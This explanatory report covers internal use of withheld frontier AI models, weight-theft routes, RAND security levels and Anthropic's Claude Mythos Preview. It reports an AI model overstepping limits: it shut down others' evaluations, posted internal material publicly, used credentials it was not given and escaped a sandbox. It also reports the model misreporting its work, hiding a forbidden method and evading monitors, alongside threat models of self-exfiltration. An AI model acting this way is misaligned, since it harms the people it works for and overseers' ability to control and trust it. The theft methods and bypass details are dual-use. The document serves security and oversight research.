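# Internal research use of a frontier model withheld from public release

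## What it means to withhold a model and keep using it

A company that has trained a new AI model can sell access to it, publish it or keep it to itself. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, have each withheld a model because they thought it too dangerous for the public, and have continued to use it inside the company. A withheld model is a trained model that its developer has decided not to release, for now or for good. Staff test it, safety researchers study how it works, mathematicians give it problems and engineers use it to write code. They all need access to the model, and a thief may be able to get in the same way they do.

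Even models that reach the public normally go through a period of internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that frontier developers, those building the most capable models of the day, use their newest models in-house for weeks or months before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from OpenAI. The company had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and it finished Voice Engine, a model that generates speech, in late 2022 but kept it in-house until early 2024.

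By late 2026, it was no longer obvious that the internal-only period would end. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt these can ever be released safely. People inside and outside the two companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Whether that is right depends on what a model physically consists of and who can access it.

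### Weights, and two kinds of access

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. In a study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024) describes them as combining everything expensive about a model: the data, the computing power and the improvements in method. It cites training costs of a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the file avoids those costs. According to RAND, the thief would then need only the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, and computers to run the model. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND estimated in 2024 that running the model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

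The developer cannot take a stolen copy back. When a customer misuses a model over the internet, the company can close the account, because every request passes through its own machines. A stolen copy runs on somebody else's machines, so the developer cannot see the requests or switch it off, and the thief can pass on as many copies as they like. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Stability AI opened its image generation model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, intending to publish the weights later, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days afterwards. That leak mostly disrupted a release schedule, but a leak of a model the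 developer never meant to publish would undo the decision to withhold it.

Weight access is the ability to read or copy a model's weights. Query access is the ability to send the model requests and read its answers, without being able to read its weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, uses a common three-way vocabulary for outside testers. "Black-box" access allows only queries, "white-box" access includes the weights, architecture and training data, and "grey-box" access falls between the two. A grey-box tester might see the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word, or train the model further on their own examples, without having the weights.

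Query access is also risky. A user can ask for harmful help, or use the model's answers to train an imitation of it, which is called distillation and is on RAND's list of ways to steal a model. But the developer can log, limit and block queries, which it can't do once someone outside the company has a copy of the model's weights.

Two technical facts help a company protect a frontier model's weights while it uses the model internally. The weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice. And most uses of a model, RAND observes, do not require free read access to the full weights, so a company can give users an interface that runs the model but makes the weights hard to copy. At least in principle, thousands of employees could then query a model that only a handful could copy. The know-how behind a model is harder to lock up than the weights, which are a single thing.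 *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this know-how is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation.

### From the training run to the internal server

A developer first pretrains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then post-trains it to be an assistant that behaves as the company wants. During this process the developer saves snapshots of the model, as described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company declined to release generally in April of that year. Each snapshot is a set of weights, and a late one may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Several files worth stealing can therefore exist before anyone decides whether to release the model.

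The developer usually also has a helpful-only version of the model, which has no safeguards against harmful requests. When an ordinary assistant refuses to help with a weapon, an evaluator learns very little about what the model knows. The helpful-only version answers as well as it can, so it gives a better measure of what the model could do for an attacker who got around its safeguards. It is also the worst version to have stolen, because the thief would not need to remove the refusals.

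The company then loads the weights onto servers and lets its own people send requests to the model. This is internal deployment, which means making a model available for use only within the organisation that built it. The definition follows Stix and colleagues, who work mostly at the evaluation company Apollo Research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use nearly the same definition but add that the system must already be doing useful work, which separates internal deployment from development. They admit that the line is hard to find in practice. A model can go from being an experiment to being relied on daily without anyone identifying a moment when it was deployed.

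RAND names five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal deployment, a public interface over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises. Withholding the model closes the public interface and, normally, the installation elsewhere, so strangers cannot ask the model to attack a bank or collect its answers to train an imitation. The first three environments stay the same, with the same snapshots, helpful-only version, servers and account holders. The closure may also be partial, since a developer can withhold a model from the public and still lend it to chosen partners.

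In some respects the internal version is more dangerous than a public one. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that run with fewer safeguards because the users are employees rather than anonymous customers. These systems can also have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs, which no customer would be allowed to do. Stix and colleagues suspect that companies also have less incentive to spend money on the safety of internal systems, because customers don't see them fail. That part of their case was largely inference, since they acknowledged that in April 2025 there was very little public evidence about how any company had set up its internal models.

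### Three uses inside the company

"Internal use" covers at least three activities, which differ in how many people need access to the model and how deep that access must be.

Studying the model comes first. Evaluators want to know whether it can find security holes in software or help to make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its users or games its tests. For most of this work they need query access, preferably to the helpful-only version as well as the normal one. But testers can try only so many inputs and, as Hurel and colleagues note, may be wrong about why the model gave a particular answer. To examine the computation itself, safety researchers need to read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it produces while working on an answer. They need to alter the weights if they want to find out how easily further training changes its behaviour. The people who study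 a model may be few, but some of them need deeper access than anyone else in the company. Hurel and colleagues point out that each step deeper makes an evaluation more rigorous but adds security risk. An interface of the kind RAND recommends would ease this tradeoff, because researchers could read activations or order a training run without being able to take the weights.

The second use, other science, is probably the easiest of the three to contain. Mills gives two examples from 2026. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Mathematicians need only the model's answers, so query access is enough, and the group of users can be small. Pure mathematics also doesn't require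 connecting the model to the company's code or the internet, though a project in genetics, for example, may well need databases and other tools.

Automating the developer's own work is much harder to confine. Engineers and researchers across the company use the model, often through agents, which are models that run with tools such as a command line and take many steps on their own. In an April 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic described heavy internal use of Claude Mythos Preview for coding, data generation and other work by agents. An engineer needs only query access to submit a task and get back finished code, but the agent does the work on the company's own systems, with whatever permissions it has. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that such an agent could have permission to read, change or run its own weights or those of its successor. This could happen without anyone deciding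 to give software access to the weights, if the engineers who set up the agent's permissions and the people who store the weights had not made sure that those permissions excluded the weights.

Companies also have the strongest commercial incentive for this third use. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour in an AI company, and Stix and colleagues expect the benefits of automating their work to be so large that companies may come to prefer internal use to sales. Companies will therefore be most reluctant to restrict this use, even though it puts the most people and agents in contact with the model.

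### From GPT-2 to METR's argument

The first well-known case of withholding was GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but declined to publish the trained model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as fake news articles, impersonations and phishing messages. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead. In May it described its approach as staged release, which meant gradually publishing a family of models from smaller to larger, with time at each stage to see how people used them. That month it published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones, including the full model, with partners in AI and security research. About nine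 months after the announcement, OpenAI published the full model, including its weights, partly to help others detect text that GPT-2 had written.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and conceded that other researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce its results, but it hoped to gain time. Every harm it listed came from people outside the company generating text, a risk that withholding the weights addressed. The announcement doesn't discuss theft, OpenAI's own employees, or what GPT-2 might do if left running. There was little need to, since the model wrote reasonable samples only about half the time on familiar subjects.

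That reasoning works when a model is like a consumer product, which poses a danger only once it reaches customers. In January 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued that this was no longer true of powerful models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised the large developers' safety policies for centring on tests before public release. Such tests suit cars, toys and medical devices, but METR argued that they come too late for a technology that can harm the public while it is still in the laboratory. It compared powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strict security long before deployment.

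METR saw three ways in which the harm could come about:

- Someone steals the model, or the methods behind it, and uses it to do damage.
- Employees misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons, with nobody outside in a position to know.
- The model, running as an agent, pursues goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage research or exfiltrate its own weights, which means moving them out of the company's systems without permission. METR thought this could happen even during training.

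A footnote to the argument discusses what a company can undo. If a company regrets a public release, it can take the model offline, which stops misuse through that channel. It can also stop internal use. But it can't undo the risk created by training just by shutting the model down, because once the weights exist, somebody can steal them even if no one ever runs the model again. Switching off a withheld model without deleting it therefore deals with the second and third dangers but leaves the first, theft, in place.

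METR based its argument on what powerful models would make possible and cited no actual incidents. The third danger has since become less hypothetical. Mills lists a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, among the 2026 safety incidents caused by unreleased models.

METR considered tests before release necessary, but instead of more of them it recommended earlier checks. It wanted companies to forecast what a model will be able to do before training starts and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It asked companies to secure the weights they already had before building more powerful models, and to monitor what staff and agents did with them. It also wanted the public to be told about dangerous capabilities and the company's plans for handling them, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. METR granted that transparency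 can reduce security to some extent, because a secret model is partly protected by thieves not knowing it exists.

At least one company had done something like the earlier testing by 2026. In February of that year, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before opening it to wide use by staff. It was the company's first such review, prompted by worry that the model might damage its own systems. A check at that point can catch a model that misbehaves as an agent, but it comes too late to affect the risk of theft because the weights are already in storage.

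## How staff, systems and copies become routes to theft

Most later work on protecting stored weights starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study. Its researchers interviewed about thirty experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get at a model's weights. They included a method if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that had stayed secret. The researchers then estimated which attackers could carry out each method and what a company would need to stop them.

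### Five levels, defined by the attacker

RAND defines its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a company can probably keep out. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main protections for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Only some staff have access, and a log records who used it |
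| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted weights, on servers and never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies, which staff use only through restricted interfaces |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection |

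RAND defines routine operations as those that a leading state can mount more than 100 times a year. SL5 is meant to protect against the handful that such a state cares about most. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) compare one of these top-priority operations to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of what the public knows. Their paper, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, is a preliminary draft written with advice from security staff at several AI companies.

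SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a company can meet it in full and still have no defence against an employee who decides to copy the weights. RAND calls this one of the biggest risks at that level. From SL3 upwards, RAND assumes that some defences will fail and asks for independent layers, each of which should hold even if an attacker has broken all the others. It asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

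The 38 methods fall into nine classes. Four are conventional hacking: running unauthorised code on a company machine, stealing or guessing credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them, for example by finding a second copy of the weights on a less secure server. A fifth class is specific to AI and includes distillation and exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. The other four are eavesdropping and similar ways into closed networks, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, and exploiting people through bribery, extortion or a spy placed among job applicants.

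Withholding a model mostly helps against distillation. Townsend reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in September 2026 that Chinese AI companies were distilling American frontier models. To distill a withheld model, those companies would first need an account at the developer or one of its partners. Nearly all other methods of theft work as well against a withheld model as against a public one. RAND warns that spending heavily on defenses against one class of attack does not close a gap in the defenses against another.

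### Where the leading developers stand

AI companies don't publish a score on this scale, so the available figures are estimates or leaks. In a talk in May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few had begun SL4, and that some were much further behind (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which SL2 forbids.

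A year later, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) put frontier companies at broadly SL3. The newest assessment is slightly worse. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, citing two people familiar with the matter. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises the report as placing both companies at or just below SL3, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarises it as placing them below SL3. The difference matters because SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. On either reading, a skilled state group could probably get in.

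In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report for the think tank IAPS, Acharya and Delaney warn that the systems companies run internally may be well ahead of public ones in hacking, biology and AI research. That makes them a prime target for states, and the industry's security is, in their judgment, probably too weak to stop such attackers. They also worry that the systems themselves might act harmfully, for example by making rogue copies on company servers. They want AI companies to learn from the strict routines of nuclear and biological research, and the US government to evaluate more internal systems and give the industry intelligence support.

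*Closing the AI Security Gap* makes a narrower proposal, which it calls differential security. A company would list all the models it runs internally, identify those more dangerous than its best public model, and by default give them protection that could stop leading state groups. OpenAI's safety policy already covers part of this by requiring extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches its highest danger threshold, "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release it. But the essay points out that a company may never test some internal variants against the threshold, and untested variants will not trigger the extra safeguards.

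In an essay for IFP, a US think tank, Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, argues that a company bears only a fraction of the harm a stolen model could do, and falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. Nevo also writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against an operation that a state treats as a top priority.

### Copies and people

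RAND's most urgent advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, because a thief needs only one copy and will look for the worst-protected one. At SL2, a researcher may put the weights on another server to run an experiment, as long as the same rules apply there. At SL3, researchers can no longer do this. The company keeps a small number of central copies, perhaps one each for training, research and everyday use, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve any new one.

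RAND also wants fewer people to have access to the weights. Its SL3 benchmark allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limits on the output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that no company could secure its weights without restricting access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

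A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose that each person with weight access has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, or of letting an attacker in, during a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance that all *n* people get through the year without a breach is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With an assumed yearly chance per person (*p*) of 0.1%, the chance of a breach in a year is about 1% for 10 people, 4.9% for 50, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Nobody has measured *p* for AI companies, and the results depend heavily on it. If *p* were 1%, the chance of a breach for a group of 50 would be about 39%. The risk also accumulates for as long as the file exists. If 50 people keep their access for five years, the chance of a breach reaches 22% even at the assumed 0.1%. This is a reason to worry about withholding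 a model indefinitely, although a stolen model is worth less once public models have caught up with it.

The formula assumes that each person's risk is independent, but colleagues use the same software and login system, so one flaw can expose many of them together. Suppose the 50 people work in ten teams of five, and anything that compromises one member of a team compromises all five. The chance of at least one breach then falls from 4.9% to 1%, because there are only ten independent risks.

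The same overlap weakens a standard defence, the rule that two people must approve any sensitive action. If the 50 risks were independent, the chance of an attacker controlling at least two people in the same year would be 0.12%. With the ten teams it would be 1%, because an attacker who controls one team member can also get the second approval. The approvers should therefore come from different teams and use different systems.

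A foreign intelligence service will look for an employee with debts, or with relatives it can threaten, so the most vulnerable person in the group may matter more than the average one. A small group is also easier to vet and watch, so adding people can raise *p* as well as *n*.

### Using the weights without being able to take them

The caps are less painful if most employees work through the copy-resistant interfaces that RAND recommends. Its SL3 benchmark describes three kinds.

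In one arrangement, staff can call only functions that the security team has reviewed. For ordinary questions, they use a function that takes text and returns text. Researchers who train the model further get two more functions, one that runs an input through the model and returns the final layer's output, and one that sends a correction signal backward through it. The review has to be thorough because functions that look harmless can leak the weights. If a function returns a single weight on request, an employee can call it repeatedly until they have the whole model.

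Another arrangement lets researchers run any code next to the weights but limits how much data can leave. RAND suggests a server with one channel for uploading code and another that returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. Alternatively, perhaps 50 approved researchers could each have an account with a monthly quota of one gigabyte. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 160 years to extract a two-terabyte model, and an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 40 months.

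The last option is a computer or network with no outside connections, in a room that nobody may enter or leave with an electronic device. People there can do whatever they want with the weights, on the assumption that they can't carry much away in their heads or on paper. RAND thought this was promising for the most flexible research but expensive and hard to scale.

### What each internal use adds

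Any machine that runs a model needs the weights, even if it only answers a programming question. Uses of the model differ in who writes the code on that machine. When engineers ask for coding help, one serving program handles everyone's requests. The security team can inspect that program and then watch for changes.

Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside a model, can't work like that for long. They may want to record the activations in one layer, change a few of them and see how the answer shifts, then try something else the next day. They usually load the weights into their own program, and a program that can calculate with the weights can generally also save them to disk. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability gives its users full weight access, so it doesn't fit any of RAND's three alternatives.

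Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, also needs the weights, because the training program has to work out how much each one should change and then produce a new set. The two-function interface could keep the researcher away from the file, but the company would still have one more model to guard. Thiergart and colleagues put both activities, along with training and ordinary running of the model, inside what they call weight enclaves. These are isolated sections of a network that is cut off from the outside, and they run only code that someone has tested and signed. Researchers could continue their work, but they would have to wait for approval of each new piece of code.

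Safety research also creates variants that are more dangerous if stolen than the original. Besides helpful-only versions, *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists models trained on dangerous material to see how capable they could become, and "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to cheat or deceive in order to study that behaviour. A small team may keep such a model on its own servers for a single experiment, with few people looking after it. RAND's advice on central storage is meant to prevent copies like this.

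Evaluators who only query the model add less risk of theft. Each needs an account and perhaps an API key, a string of characters that lets a program send requests. Someone who steals a key can query the model until the company cancels the key. Losing a key to the helpful-only version is worse, so the company has good reason to put that version on a separate system with fewer users.

Scientific use adds little further exposure to theft as long as the only users are a small group, such as a dozen mathematicians. The exposure grows if outside collaborators join, because they use their own laptops and rely on their own employers' security.

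Automating the company's own work adds the most accounts and machines. To serve thousands of employees and their agents, the company loads the weights onto more servers, possibly in several data centres. The agents can also become insiders in the same sense as employees. Each agent needs its own credentials for the systems it works on. Some agents will write software that later runs close to the weights, so it is important that people other than the agent's user check the code. An agent can also act on a malicious instruction it reads in a document or web page, and RAND's list of attacks includes tricking a model into running code in this way.

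Company-wide use may also remove the main security advantage of withholding a model. A withheld model doesn't have to accept requests from outside, so it could run on a closed network. If engineers use it through agents on ordinary office machines, the company has connected it to the internet. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable states. The SL5 draft, intended mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research, would instead put all of that work on a network with no external connections, in shielded buildings where nobody may bring a wireless device.

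### Why developers limit outgoing data

Because a model's weights are so large, limiting how fast data can leave the network can stop a thief who has got past every other defence. If the weights take up two terabytes, copying them out takes about 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second. At one megabyte a second it takes about 23 days, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing. At RAND's figure of 400 kilobytes an hour, it would take about 570 years. The limit works even if the company doesn't know how the attacker got in, because no attack can send data faster than the connection allows.

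For SL4, RAND proposes that hardware enforce the limit, for example through cables that can't carry more, and that no more than about 5% of the weights' size leave in a year. RAND warns against basing that figure on the full file, because a thief could store each weight less precisely, in four bits instead of sixteen, and still have a model that performs well. In some designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file's size, which would cut the 23 days to a little over two.

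Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth. In May 2025 it listed these controls, along with two-person approval, among the measures protecting its weights against non-state attackers. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the company enforces the limits in its network instead of in hardware, so they fall short of SL4. An attacker who took control of the network equipment might be able to remove them.

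Heavy internal use makes it much harder to keep the limits low. If 1,000 employees each have one agent running day and night, and each agent produces 100 tokens a second at four bytes a token, the agents together send out 400 kilobytes of text a second. That is more than 12 terabytes a year, or six times the size of the model. RAND's 5% ceiling would allow about three kilobytes a second. A dozen mathematicians reading proofs would hardly use any of that, but the agents would need more than 100 times as much. If the company raises the ceiling for them, it also leaves room for a thief to hide pieces of the weights in the ordinary traffic.

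Some of the experts RAND consulted thought output limits were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to it. Both may be right about different uses. Researchers have since looked for ways to make the limits bearable. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) relies on text compressing far better than weights do, so a company can compress the model's answers and set a lower limit. Even if the agents' text shrank to a tenth of its size, it would still be over ten times RAND's ceiling. The paper also suggests having the strongest model give only very short answers to a weaker one, which would then write out the full text.

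Thiergart and colleagues similarly suggest that the company could remove the model's long written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or release only its plan for an experiment and have less capable models carry it out. Both schemes save bandwidth by limiting what staff get from the more capable model.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes another precaution, which is to let a message leave the server only if it answers an incoming request. Software hidden on the server could then no longer send the weights out unprompted, and the thief would need an accomplice or a stolen account to request them. This check is strong when requests are few. If thousands of agents were sending requests all day, an accomplice's requests would be hard to spot, so the company would also need to know who is behind each request and monitor the traffic.

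The same limits apply when the company legitimately moves a model to a second data centre, because the whole file has to leave the first. Under the SL5 draft, staff would carry it there on encrypted drives. Anyone who can authorise such a transfer can bypass the bandwidth limit, which explains why RAND's smallest cap, 20 people, applies to making copies.

### What thieves are known to have taken

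No theft of a withheld frontier model's weights is publicly known as of early December 2026, but one could have gone undetected or undisclosed. RAND says most advanced, persistent intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it spoke to said the great majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company involved know-how. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The stolen secrets concerned the supercomputing systems that Google uses for AI. In 2023, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said documents showed plans to replicate and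 upgrade Google's computing platform there, Business Today (2026) reports.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, as The Standard reported in *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The trade-secret convictions stood. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and in October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, as MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned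 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A bandwidth limit designed to protect weights would not have stopped him. Assuming three kilobytes a page, 3,000 pages are nine megabytes, which could be sent out in nine seconds even at the slower of the two speeds in the example above. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated this kind of theft, through people and careless procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Their main remedy is to divide the know-how so that few people have all of it. That is difficult in a company where everyone works with the same new model and discusses how it behaves.

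A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In 2026 a few contractors gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release. They worked for data-labelling firms and exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks while the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were not blocking anything.

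Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip. It contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors had only query access and took no weights, so cancelling their access was enough to end it.

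## Internal use of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, the model those contractors accessed, is also the best-documented case of a model that a company withholds from the public but lets its own staff use widely. Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages, which lists what went wrong while employees were using the model.

### From training to the announcement

While Claude Mythos Preview was still in training, Anthropic saw signs that it would be much more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model at the time, so it required staff to wait for the 24-hour review before using the new model. Previously, staff could use a new snapshot, including as a coding agent, as soon as its results during training looked good enough. The model passed the review, and Anthropic made an early version available to staff on February 24.

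Testing then showed that the model could, without human help, find unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them. Because of these findings, Anthropic decided to offer it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. Its employees were apparently already using the model by then. On April 7, six weeks after opening it to staff, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, published the system card and said it did not plan to release the model generally.

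Anthropic adds in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and judged them to be low. The assessment did not cover hacking, the main reason for withholding the model.

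Anthropic still used the model widely inside the company after the decision. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, staff were using the model in research, model training, security and the building of safeguards, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days. It had no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic said it could not rely on limited permissions alone to rule out any of the kinds of sabotage that worried it, including the model exfiltrating its own weights.

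### What the 24-hour review covered

During the review, Anthropic did not use the model for agent work and gave only a small group access to it. Specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel.

Several of these tested whether the model would misbehave. An automated auditor put it through simulated situations, and researchers ran a second version after suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising that it was being tested. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys, which other protections depend on. The team also replayed a week of real prompts from Anthropic's coding agents and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training.

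Other assessments measured how well the model could hide misbehaviour. They tested how well it could evade safeguards, how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down, and whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The team combined the results into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before allowing agents to use the model.

The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure. In one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at finishing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes misreported its work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it had not, or by submitting a proof it knew was wrong.

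In a later retrospective, Anthropic called the exercise a coarse check on the most acute risks. The exercise had not tested the model enough in long agent sessions, which concerned the company most. The automated auditor had trouble faking very long sessions convincingly, and many of the worst behaviours were too rare to find without a great many transcripts. The one-day deadline also pushed the team to focus on the most blatant failures. Anthropic added that because only a few people had access during the test, the model encountered fewer kinds of situation than it would in everyday use.

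The company still thought the review worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the tools that agents use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important and overlooked detail. The review may be the easiest part of the case to reuse, since any developer could hold one before giving staff access to a model.

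### What later use revealed

Anthropic says it found the most concerning behaviours only through monitored internal use after the review. It counted a few dozen significant incidents. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model.

In ordinary work, the model sometimes went much further than its user wanted. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful, it shut down all other users' similar evaluations too, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another employee asked for help with a technical task and found that the model had posted internal material on a public website. In several cases it searched for and used login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately not given it, including credentials for messaging and for the company's code.

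In rare cases, earlier versions also tried to hide what they had done. One obtained the exact answer to an estimation problem by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its submission should not look too accurate. In episodes like this, interpretability researchers found activation patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous.

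Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish its assigned tasks by unwanted means and was not serving a hidden goal. That is reassuring about the model's intentions, but such incidents can still harm security. An agent that publishes internal work to finish a task can leak know-how just as a careless employee can, and one that collects spare credentials can become more useful to an attacker who takes control of it.

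Anthropic did not know how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them, and admits that this kind of surprise sets "a concerning precedent." Its main monitoring system analyzed transcripts after the model had acted, so it could help staff investigate and repair damage but not necessarily prevent it, which is a serious weakness when model weights are at risk. For the most autonomous work, Anthropic also used isolated environments or filters that blocked risky actions, though the company thought the model could probably bypass at least one of these.

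Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response to what staff found. It says the final version was greatly improved, although it still took reckless shortcuts when the stakes were lower. The company also found the model very valuable in early internal use. Employees reported that it completed harder tasks than Opus 4.6, and more reliably.

### Whether a smaller group could have found the same

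The gap between the review and later experience is good evidence that people learn things from using a withheld model that they would miss in a short test. It is weaker evidence that the whole company had to use the model. The review involved a few people for one day and the later internal use involved many people for six weeks, so either the extra time or the extra users could explain the gap.

In at least one well-known incident, which happened during a test, a simulated user asked an early version of the model to escape from an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher running the evaluation. The model succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of the escape on several obscure but public websites. The weights were on a separate system, and the model showed no ability to reach them. In training, the model had similarly got around network restrictions in about 0.01%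 of episodes. Anthropic had therefore seen something like this behaviour without any company-wide use, but had not known whether it would carry over into real work.

Rarer behaviours take more responses to observe. If a behaviour occurs independently in a fraction *r* of the model's responses, the formula used earlier for breaches gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in about 3/*r* responses. During internal use, Anthropic detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%. If these limits were the actual rates, a 95% chance of seeing at least one example would require about 30,000 responses for the first and 1.5 million for the second.

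If, for illustration, each engineer and their agents generated 1,000 responses a day, a group of 50 would pass 30,000 responses on the first day and reach 1.5 million after 30 days, within the six weeks between internal release and the announcement. A group of 1,000 would reach 1.5 million in a day and a half. If the true rates were a tenth of these limits, the group of 50 would need ten months for the rarer behaviour.

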